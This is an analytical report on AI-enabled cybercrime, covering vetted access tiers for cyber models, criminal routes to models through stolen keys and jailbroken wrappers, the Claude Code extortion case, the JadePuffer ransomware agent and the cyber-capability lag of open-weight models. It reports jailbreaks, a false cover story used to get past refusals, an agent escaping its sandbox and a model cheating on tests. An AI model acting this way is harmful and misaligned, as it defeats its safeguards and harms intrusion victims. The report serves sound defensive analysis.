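| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification; a description of the work | None by default | Two days |
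| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Evidence of professional security work; staff background checks | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent client reference or a redacted report. Government teams that test their own systems by attacking them can also apply.

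Even for approved users, every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to check for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. However, some organisations have an exemption that lets them use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their conversations.

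Most people who use Mythos for defence may never prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. Anthropic therefore also runs Mythos inside security products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch, so customers can't ask it for an exploit.

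Ordinary customers use Fable 5.2 rather than Mythos 5.2, which makes the published scores easy to misread. *Claude Fable 5.2*, published by Anthropic, lists a score of 89.6 percent on the CVE Rediscovery benchmark in the column for Fable 5.2, but a small label attributes it to Mythos 5.2. There is no score for Fable with its cyber safeguards on, which is how most customers use it. The Mythos score would not apply to every approved user either, because the safeguards differ between tiers.

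### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced plans for tiered access in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) and had three levels running by May 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how they differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw. The same model wrote the exploit for a vetted user but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive, wrote a tool for running the exploit against a live website and successfully tested it on a local server.

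In August OpenAI reorganised this access under the name Daybreak. The Blue tier gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters. The Red tier gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training in finding unknown flaws and building exploits. This version is also less likely to refuse requests.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the separate effects of removing a model's filters and training it further. OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login, and counted how often they complied. Sol completed 1.5 percent with its filters on and only 2.0 percent with them off, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had further training, completed 95.0 percent, up from 57.3 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. For these requests, the further training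 accounts for nearly all of the difference between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it brings GPT-5.6-Cyber close to the helpful-only models that developers use in testing.

That result measures willingness rather than ability. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full attack, Sol on the Blue tier did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. So Sol can build difficult exploits, and it evidently cooperates in some settings, presumably because a benchmark looks less like a crime than the requests in the other test. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on an easier exploit benchmark but worse at finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI has since produced GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's comparison of models.

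Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier if they do authorised security work. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal attestations, restricts what they may use the models for and monitors their use. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

The release attracted criticism for its timing. Three days earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced that it was pausing some work on a stronger model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its internal risk framework. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated one level lower. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the two decisions are consistent, because the framework rates a model's capability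 and not who gets to use it. The framework's weakness is that it gives Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber the same rating, although Sol refuses nearly all of the advanced requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber carries out.

### Does vetted access favour defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that attackers will eventually have models this strong, so defenders should have them first. There is good evidence that the models find real flaws. Besides the Glasswing results, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have chained together. Google fixed the problem. The model also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could give an attacker greater control of a machine.

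Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them, and anyone else who finds an unpatched flaw can still exploit it. The defenders' head start may also be short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and by late summer it was already warning that China's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. A large company can do a lot with a few months' lead, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may struggle just to read the reports. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for securing open-source software partly addresses this.

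Restricting access also hurts defenders. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, about 100 security researchers signed a letter arguing that the order took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk, according to The Next Web. The government later restored access to Mythos 5 for a vetted group of defenders.

The same episode also supports the argument that vetted access gives the United States and its friends an offensive lead. The government was able to decide who could use the strongest models. It approved the first 20 partners to receive GPT-5.6 Sol, and it helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier. Together with a usage policy that allowed offensive operations, this gives American agencies a plausible way to use a frontier model for hacking while adversaries wait for a copy or a public release. It is less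 clear that defensive programmes such as Glasswing add to this lead, because American spies can no longer use any flaw that a partner patches, and the patches protect Chinese users as well as American ones.

### Stolen and faked accounts

A vetted account is worth stealing because it provides abilities that jailbreaking an ordinary account may not. An attacker could take over an approved user's computer, get hired by an approved company or set up a company that looks legitimate. North Korea's undercover IT workers already get hired by companies. A well-funded criminal syndicate should be able to set up a company. Waiting a year for the firm's registration to mature is easy, but hiring certified testers and producing a convincing client reference is harder. A lone criminal's easiest option is probably to get Defense Access with somebody else's identity, but that tier permits fewer offensive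 tasks.

Both companies designed their rules with this in mind. Anthropic requires organisations on the lowest tier to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will not accept long-lived keys. The user limits on the higher tiers reduce the number of people an attacker could impersonate or bribe. However, some of the requirements rely on the applicant's word, and a dishonest organisation could falsely attest that it has the right security controls.

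The developer can close a stolen account and can usually review the thief's queries, unless the victim has a retention exemption. That may not matter to an attacker who wants a single exploit, since one good session could be enough, but a long campaign would be much harder to hide. If a disloyal official misused Claude Gov, however, Anthropic would have no way of noticing, and only the government could catch the official.

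### Missing test results

Anthropic states that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement includes no results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the government models hack, how often they refuse requests to help with an attack, or how far they lag behind the newest commercial version. The risk scores might help show how often the models refuse, but even Anthropic cannot see those scores.

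The vetted commercial models are easier to judge, although most of the evidence comes from their developers. Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber with a few internal results and promised a system card later. Anyone estimating what a friendly intelligence service can do has to start from results like these and then guess at the effect of the service's own tools, secret data and staff.

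## How criminals use commercial services and underground tools

Most criminals use models that others run. They open an account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, use an account or access key that belongs to someone else, or get a tool that its seller advertises as free of restrictions.

| Route | What the criminal pays | Model behind it | What usually ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
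| Ordinary account | The normal price, or nothing during a free trial | The one advertised | A ban |
| Stolen account or key | Nothing, or a reduced price to a reseller | The victim's, unless the reseller substitutes another | The owner or the provider notices and cancels it |
| Underground tool | From nothing to about €100 a month | Often a jailbroken commercial model or a downloadable one | The provider cuts off the seller, or the seller closes the tool |

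### Misusing an ordinary account

Criminals who use ordinary accounts face the developer's refusal training, filters and monitoring. Some avoid paying the normal price. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated systems that register accounts in bulk, exploit free trials and keep switching to new accounts. Other software relays criminals' requests to the provider and hides who sent them.

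Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one of the most detailed criminal cases. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal kept a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, which contained attack methods, rules for choosing targets, and a cover story that the user was a security tester working under support contracts.

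Claude Code scanned thousands of the machines that let employees log in to company networks remotely. Once inside a network, it collected passwords and looked for important systems. It also disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and tried new disguises when the first ones failed.

Ransomware usually encrypts a victim's files, but this criminal threatened to publish them instead. Claude sorted the stolen data, studied each victim's finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It did not report whether any victim paid.

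Anthropic concluded that one person with AI can now have the impact of an entire criminal team. That seems fair about speed and scale, but the case is weaker evidence about skill, because the person involved already knew which techniques to ask for and how to organise an attack. That person looks more like RAND's OC2 professional than its OC1 amateur.

A British ransomware seller in the same report better fits the description of an amateur. Anthropic judged that this person could not write encryption code or fix complex faults without Claude. The seller still offered a basic ransomware program for $400, a full kit with a control panel for $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software for $1,200. The buyers did not need an AI account, and banning the seller would not let Anthropic take back what they had already bought.

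Criminals have also used AI for more difficult work. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several prominent cybercriminals were planning to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook layout and invented severity score. It did not think its own Gemini had been used, and it did not name another model, so the criminals could have used any of the three routes.

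### Stolen accounts and keys

A program that uses a hosted model sends a key, much like a password, with each request, and the provider bills the key's owner. Developers often leave these keys in public code, mobile apps and websites by mistake. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys. Criminals also take keys from infected computers, or plant malicious code in software packages that developers install, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

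The thief pays nothing, and the owner may not notice until the bill arrives. IBM's *LLMjacking* gives the example of a small startup whose bill rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. Unit 42 responded to thefts in which a reseller put exposed keys to use within minutes, and charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped it. Some attackers run up the bill to hurt the victim, which the security company CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting, according to Business Standard (2026).

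These losses show that an attacker's own money may not limit how much AI they can use. RAND's amateur has up to $1,000 for an entire operation. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, the startup's $82,000 would have paid for about two billion output tokens. A lone thief could have a large group's computing budget for a few days, though probably not the group's ability to use it well. The million-dollar loss is less relevant because the reseller would have shared the stolen access among many customers.

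Unit 42 calls these resellers "transfer stations". They advertise on marketplaces such as China's Taobao, pool many keys behind one service and switch between them automatically. Many of their customers are just programmers looking for a discount. Similar networks supply the Chinese developers who distil Claude. The security company Sophos found newly arrived sellers on underground forums offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and other users quickly endorsed them.

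A criminal who buys access to a frontier model from a reseller has no easy way to check which model is answering. Unit 42 warns that transfer stations may pass requests to weaker models. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' own Claude logins, which it sold to other resellers.

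Someone who steals keys directly avoids that problem. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. Anthropic counted 42 targeted organisations, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of them. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks using a key stolen from one victim to attack others, including a French retail chain.

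The model's refusal training and the owner's usual filters still apply when a thief uses a stolen key. The main difference is that the provider's records point to the owner, who may lose access instead of the thief. The thief's access ends when somebody notices, which can take weeks, and a thief with more stolen keys can then switch to another.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the use of stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote tools to bypass the service's safeguards. The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels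 of service and price.

Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. It also alleges that some of the providers' systems worked with Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services. Sellers could offer stolen access for cyberattacks in the same way, although this case did not involve hacking advice.

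The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. After the case became public in January 2025, members speculated about one another's identities and posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Some of the suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame other people. One email, from an anonymous informant who may have had a grudge, described a proxy (a server that passes on customers' requests) with more than 3,500 users.

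In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it believed lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's claims are allegations in a civil case, and the Virginia court hearing it has little power over someone in Iran. A member living in Britain or the United States is at greater risk because police there can arrest them.

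### Tools sold as unrestricted

WormGPT appeared on a hacking forum in the summer of 2023 as a chatbot without restrictions. It was based on the open-weight model GPT-J and cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025). One of its creators soon shut it down, and other sellers then adopted the name.

The security company Cato Networks examined two of these later versions, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. One appeared to be a wrapper around xAI's Grok. A wrapper is a program that sends the customer's request to somebody else's model along with the seller's own instructions, in this case to ignore Grok's safeguards. The other version ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

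Xanthorox is a similar tool that depends on jailbroken commercial models, according to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), although its seller claims that it has its own model. It can still be useful to a criminal. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, testers at the security company Trend Micro asked it to write code that would disguise a malicious program. The code worked and came with clear comments and instructions. But Xanthorox could not search the internet, which made it much less useful for researching a target.

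The model behind WormGPT 4 is unknown. Lifetime access to the tool cost as little as $220 when Unit 42 examined it in 2025, according to CyberScoop. KawaiiGPT, a free alternative, took less than five minutes to set up. In August 2026, ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* gave a similar price range for such tools, from about $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access.

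At these prices, customers probably aren't getting much use of a frontier model that the seller pays for legitimately. At Fable 5.2's price, $220 buys 5.5 million output tokens, which a busy programming agent can use up quickly. A seller who offers lifetime access for $220 presumably uses a cheap model, limits each customer's use, or uses stolen API keys.

Criminals who buy access to a model from an underground seller mostly pay for convenience. A wrapper around a commercial model can be quite capable, but it works only while the seller's jailbreak and accounts do. If the seller runs a downloaded model instead, its developer cannot cut the seller off, but anyone can download the same model for free.

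ZeroFox, a security company that monitors criminal forums, found that these tools could write phishing messages and malicious code but could not take an intrusion from one stage to the next. As of August, it had not seen anyone selling a packaged kit for attacks by AI agents. It believes the people who can build such kits are keeping them for themselves, though it acknowledges that forum monitoring is a poor way to detect private tools. Free software also makes a paid kit less necessary. Anthropic found attackers using PentAGI, a publicly available framework that lets a model plan and run hacking tasks.

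### The JadePuffer attack

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described what it believed to be the first ransomware attack driven from start to finish by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the attack in detail. The attacker got in through a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. The vendor had released a patch more than a year earlier, but the victim had not installed it.

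The AI agent searched the machine for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services, then attacked a separate database server. It ran more than 600 pieces of code in all. After failing to log in to an administrator account it had created, it took no more than 31 seconds to send a 15-line fix that replaced the account. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and deleted entire databases.

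The extortion was badly done. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is an example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, but it also belongs to a real wallet. Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator had supplied it. According to a comment in its code, the agent had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

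According to ZeroFox, Sysdig confirmed that a human set up the operation, provided the servers and chose the victim. Sysdig could not determine how the attacker got the database password. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Expel analyst Aaron Walton thought the operator looked unskilled, partly because of the lost key.

The operator returned about three weeks after the first intrusion with much better software. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes EncForge, a purpose-built ransomware program that targets about 180 file types, including AI models and their training data. EncForge stores the encryption key in a form that only the operator can unlock, so a victim who pays could get the files back. The agent also escaped from the isolated environment in which Langflow was running by writing and improving six scripts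 in under five and a half minutes.

ZeroFox thinks the operator either had EncForge ready before the first attack or developed it very quickly with AI. Either way, an assessment of JadePuffer based only on that attack would have been too low within a month.

Clark does not identify the model behind the agent. ZeroFox says the operation ran on stolen or rented access to commercial models, but Sysdig's evidence does not establish this. Clark writes only that such an attack would cost almost nothing if the agent ran on stolen credentials. The operator may equally have used an open-weight model, so JadePuffer is good evidence of what an agent can do for a criminal but little evidence of how criminals prefer to get access to models.

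### Which models criminals prefer

Walton told Axios in July 2026 that hackers still favoured Claude and ChatGPT over open models, and that forum users regularly compare models and exchange jailbreaking techniques.

Later reports do not show a clear change. In August, ZeroFox found criminals buying large numbers of jailbroken chatbots and stolen accounts with commercial providers. In September, Anthropic reported several criminals using Claude.

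However, these reports probably miss many users of open models. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and ZeroFox mainly sees what people buy and sell, but nobody has to buy an open model. Some criminals also use open models through services that other people run, such as the Mixtral version of WormGPT. Commercial models probably remained more popular through the summer, but stronger open models appeared during those months, and criminals may need time to adopt them.

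### What safeguards cost an attacker

A safeguard that an attacker can defeat may still be useful if defeating it is slow, expensive or risky. Refusals are the most direct obstacle, since a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all advanced attack requests.

Refusals can also push criminals towards older models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the ability of Fable and Mythos to do harmful cyber tasks. This may partly explain why all the cyber misuse it found involved its less capable models. But Fable 5 only came out in June, so attackers had less time to misuse it, and Anthropic may not have detected every case.

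Jailbreaking tests give some idea of the effort needed to get past safeguards. In late 2025, ten attempts were enough about half the time, but by June 2026, more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, far more than the several days RAND assumes for an amateur. RAND's ten-person syndicate could do the same work in two and a half weeks, though it might also find nothing.

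Neither figure comes from observing criminals, who need only a jailbreak that works for the task at hand. That is usually easier to find than a universal one. The extortionist of August 2025 seems to have got a lot of help by giving a false job description. Criminals can also share jailbreaks, since one person may find one and then trade it on a forum or build it into a tool for hundreds of customers. But once the provider finds out how a widely shared jailbreak works, it can block it for all of them.

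Banning an attacker's accounts does not necessarily stop the attack. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated systems banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, before the group had sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two. Anthropic presents this as a success, and the group was kept from using Claude through those accounts, but its hacking campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims without them. Criminals who register accounts in bulk or stockpile stolen keys can also replace any they lose, and the extortionist's file of instructions would work just as well from a new account.

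Delays from refusals and opening new accounts matter most when an attacker has little time, for instance to exploit a newly published flaw before companies install the patch. Losing a few days matters less to someone planning to extort money over several months.

Using a hosted service can expose an attacker in ways that are hard to undo. The provider receives every request, so its records may reveal the targets, the methods and sometimes the attacker's identity. Anthropic shares such information with the authorities and other companies. A criminal who is exposed may go to prison, while a state hacker whose government protects them from arrest mainly risks losing the operation. A stolen API key hides the thief's name, but the provider can still link the requests to each other if the thief reuses servers, tools or targets.

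## How far downloadable models trail the frontier in cyber ability

A criminal who runs a downloaded model has no account to lose and leaves no records with a provider, but the model is weaker than the best closed-weight models. The open-weight lag is how much earlier closed-weight models reached the same ability. Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the lag at four to seven months for cyber work.

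### Reading the lag off a chart

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the date closed-weight models first reached its level of hacking ability and its own release date. On a chart of hacking ability against release date, the lag is the horizontal distance between the curves for the best closed-weight and open-weight models to date.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures may not hold for hacking, because a developer can train a model heavily on cyber tasks or filter cyber material out of its training data.

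The capability gap between closed and open-weight models can widen sharply while the time lag barely changes. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, it succeeded 181 times. An open-weight model as good as Opus 4.6 would have been only about two months behind the frontier in April, but nearly useless for writing these exploits.

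The lag also grows between releases. It drops when a strong open-weight model comes out, but a lag of four months in mid-June becomes five by mid-July if no better open-weight model appears. Nobody can measure the lag for an ability until an open-weight model has reached it, so every published figure describes how long open-weight models took to match a past frontier, and the lag for today's best models can only be forecast.

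### CAISI's 400-point scale

A simple average of test scores is a poor way to compare models released over several years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so a single set cannot fairly compare all past models. The leading open and closed models may both score close to 100 percent on an old test, which makes the lag seem to vanish, while all the older models score zero on a very hard new test.

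The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, deals with this by borrowing a method from school examinations called item response theory. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out the formula. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI fits θ and δ to a large table of which models solved which tasks. This puts a model that took only the newer tests on the same scale as one that took only the older tests, as long as enough other models link the two sets of tests.

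The formula is simpler in terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which equal e^(θ − δ). On CAISI's charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a model solves a task one time in ten, so its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9 and solves the task 53 percent of the time. Another 400 points raises the odds to 100 to 9, a 92 percent chance of success.

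In CAISI's published results on CTF-Archive Diamond, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent. Their odds of solving a puzzle were therefore 0.65 and 2.39, a ratio of about 3.7. If all the puzzles were equally hard, GPT-5.5 would be 400 × log₁₀(3.7), or about 227 points, ahead. CAISI estimates each task's difficulty separately and combines several benchmarks, so its own result will differ.

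CAISI shows change over time by drawing a straight line through the models that set a new record for their country, starting with OpenAI's o1. This method compares the United States with China rather than closed models with open ones, but in 2026 the two comparisons give similar results because the strongest Chinese developers have mostly published their models' weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

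### What the main tests ask a model to do

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the two kinds of cyber test it uses. The first is a set of narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws, taking a program apart to see how it works, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of these tasks to compare models over time. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

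AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a long attack without help. The range it reports most fully, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model gets up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI averages the number of steps completed over ten runs.

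A real company would be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders or defensive software, does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and was designed so that it can be completed. A model that finishes it can probably take over a small, badly defended network once somebody has got it inside, but finishing it is only weak evidence that the model could do the same to a bank.

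ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests the difficult skill of building exploits for known software flaws. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. This is roughly the position of an attacker who studies a vendor's fix to attack people who have not installed it.

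The benchmark awards up to 16 flags for each flaw. A model earns the early flags for reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and later ones for reading and writing memory at will and taking control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. CAISI reports the percentage of all flags that a model captures, so a model can get a respectable score without producing any exploit that a criminal could use to take over a machine.

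### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, AISI reported that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

The lower end of the newer range comes from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. The upper end comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

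DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the narrow tasks. On the long attack, The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it came out. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on the long attack. AISI's headline figure is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models.

Kimi K3 followed in July, and AISI and CAISI tested it jointly (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while two of the best closed models had completed it in six and seven runs out of ten.

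On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 could do much of the early work of building an exploit, capturing 32 percent of the flags, but it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The best models averaged 20. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample of such problems, Kimi K3's zero successes suggest a true success rate below about 7 percent.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights two weeks later, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's scores. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 54.4 percent to 78.0 percent.

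Z.ai also ran a timed test, in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while the closed Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 did less in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two, so an attacker cannot make up the whole difference just by running GLM-5.3 for longer.

GLM-5.3 looks much closer to the frontier of April, though. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, less than three points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also liken the two models in an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, because both can build complete exploits without human help. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*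 (2026). That fits the rise in ExploitBench score from 21–24 percent to 54 percent.

The security research company Irregular found similar progress on longer attacks. Its CyScenarioBench suite tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent stages. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any scenario in the suite. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of a scenario but never solved one. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one, but it had no verified success on Irregular's hardest suite, FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real software.

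Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once. It moved from one machine to others, built alternative connections when a path was blocked, and repaired its own scripts. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The 3 completed scenarios may include some that it failed on other attempts, and an attacker in a real network may get only one try before somebody notices.

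The most recent overall estimate is from the research organisation Epoch AI. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the downloadable model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
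| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Less than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber scale | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Irregular, first solved scenario | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.2 | About 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Nearly 5 months |
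| Lee and Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of the time | 6 to 7 months |

The fourth-column entries for Irregular and for Fasano and colleagues come from comparing release dates. Irregular traces the closed models' progress on CyScenarioBench back to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Kimi K3 came out the following July. For Fasano and colleagues, the comparison is between Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August.

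Much of the variation in this gap comes from the type of task. Open-weight models are closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long attacks, where one bad decision can waste all the earlier work. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying organised and recovering from setbacks. AISI is more cautious about results from its own cyber ranges, because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the knowledge for the next step or because it lost track of the attack.

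How far Kimi K3 trails the leaders on The Last Ones also depends on how success is measured. It looks far behind on the average number of steps completed, but it is one of the few models, along with the leaders, that have ever finished. A criminal who can attack hundreds of small companies may care more about whether a model ever finishes, while a spy with one target will care about the average.

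Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, because Mythos Preview did not yet exist in January or February, six or seven months before the weights were released. The most likely explanation is that Epoch's index covers cyber work in general, whereas Anthropic compared the models on building exploits. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit flaws, so it may be strongest at that.

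Small differences in setup can also change a score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do, which would make the true lag shorter. The joint assessment tested the American models without filters, in versions that ordinary customers cannot use.

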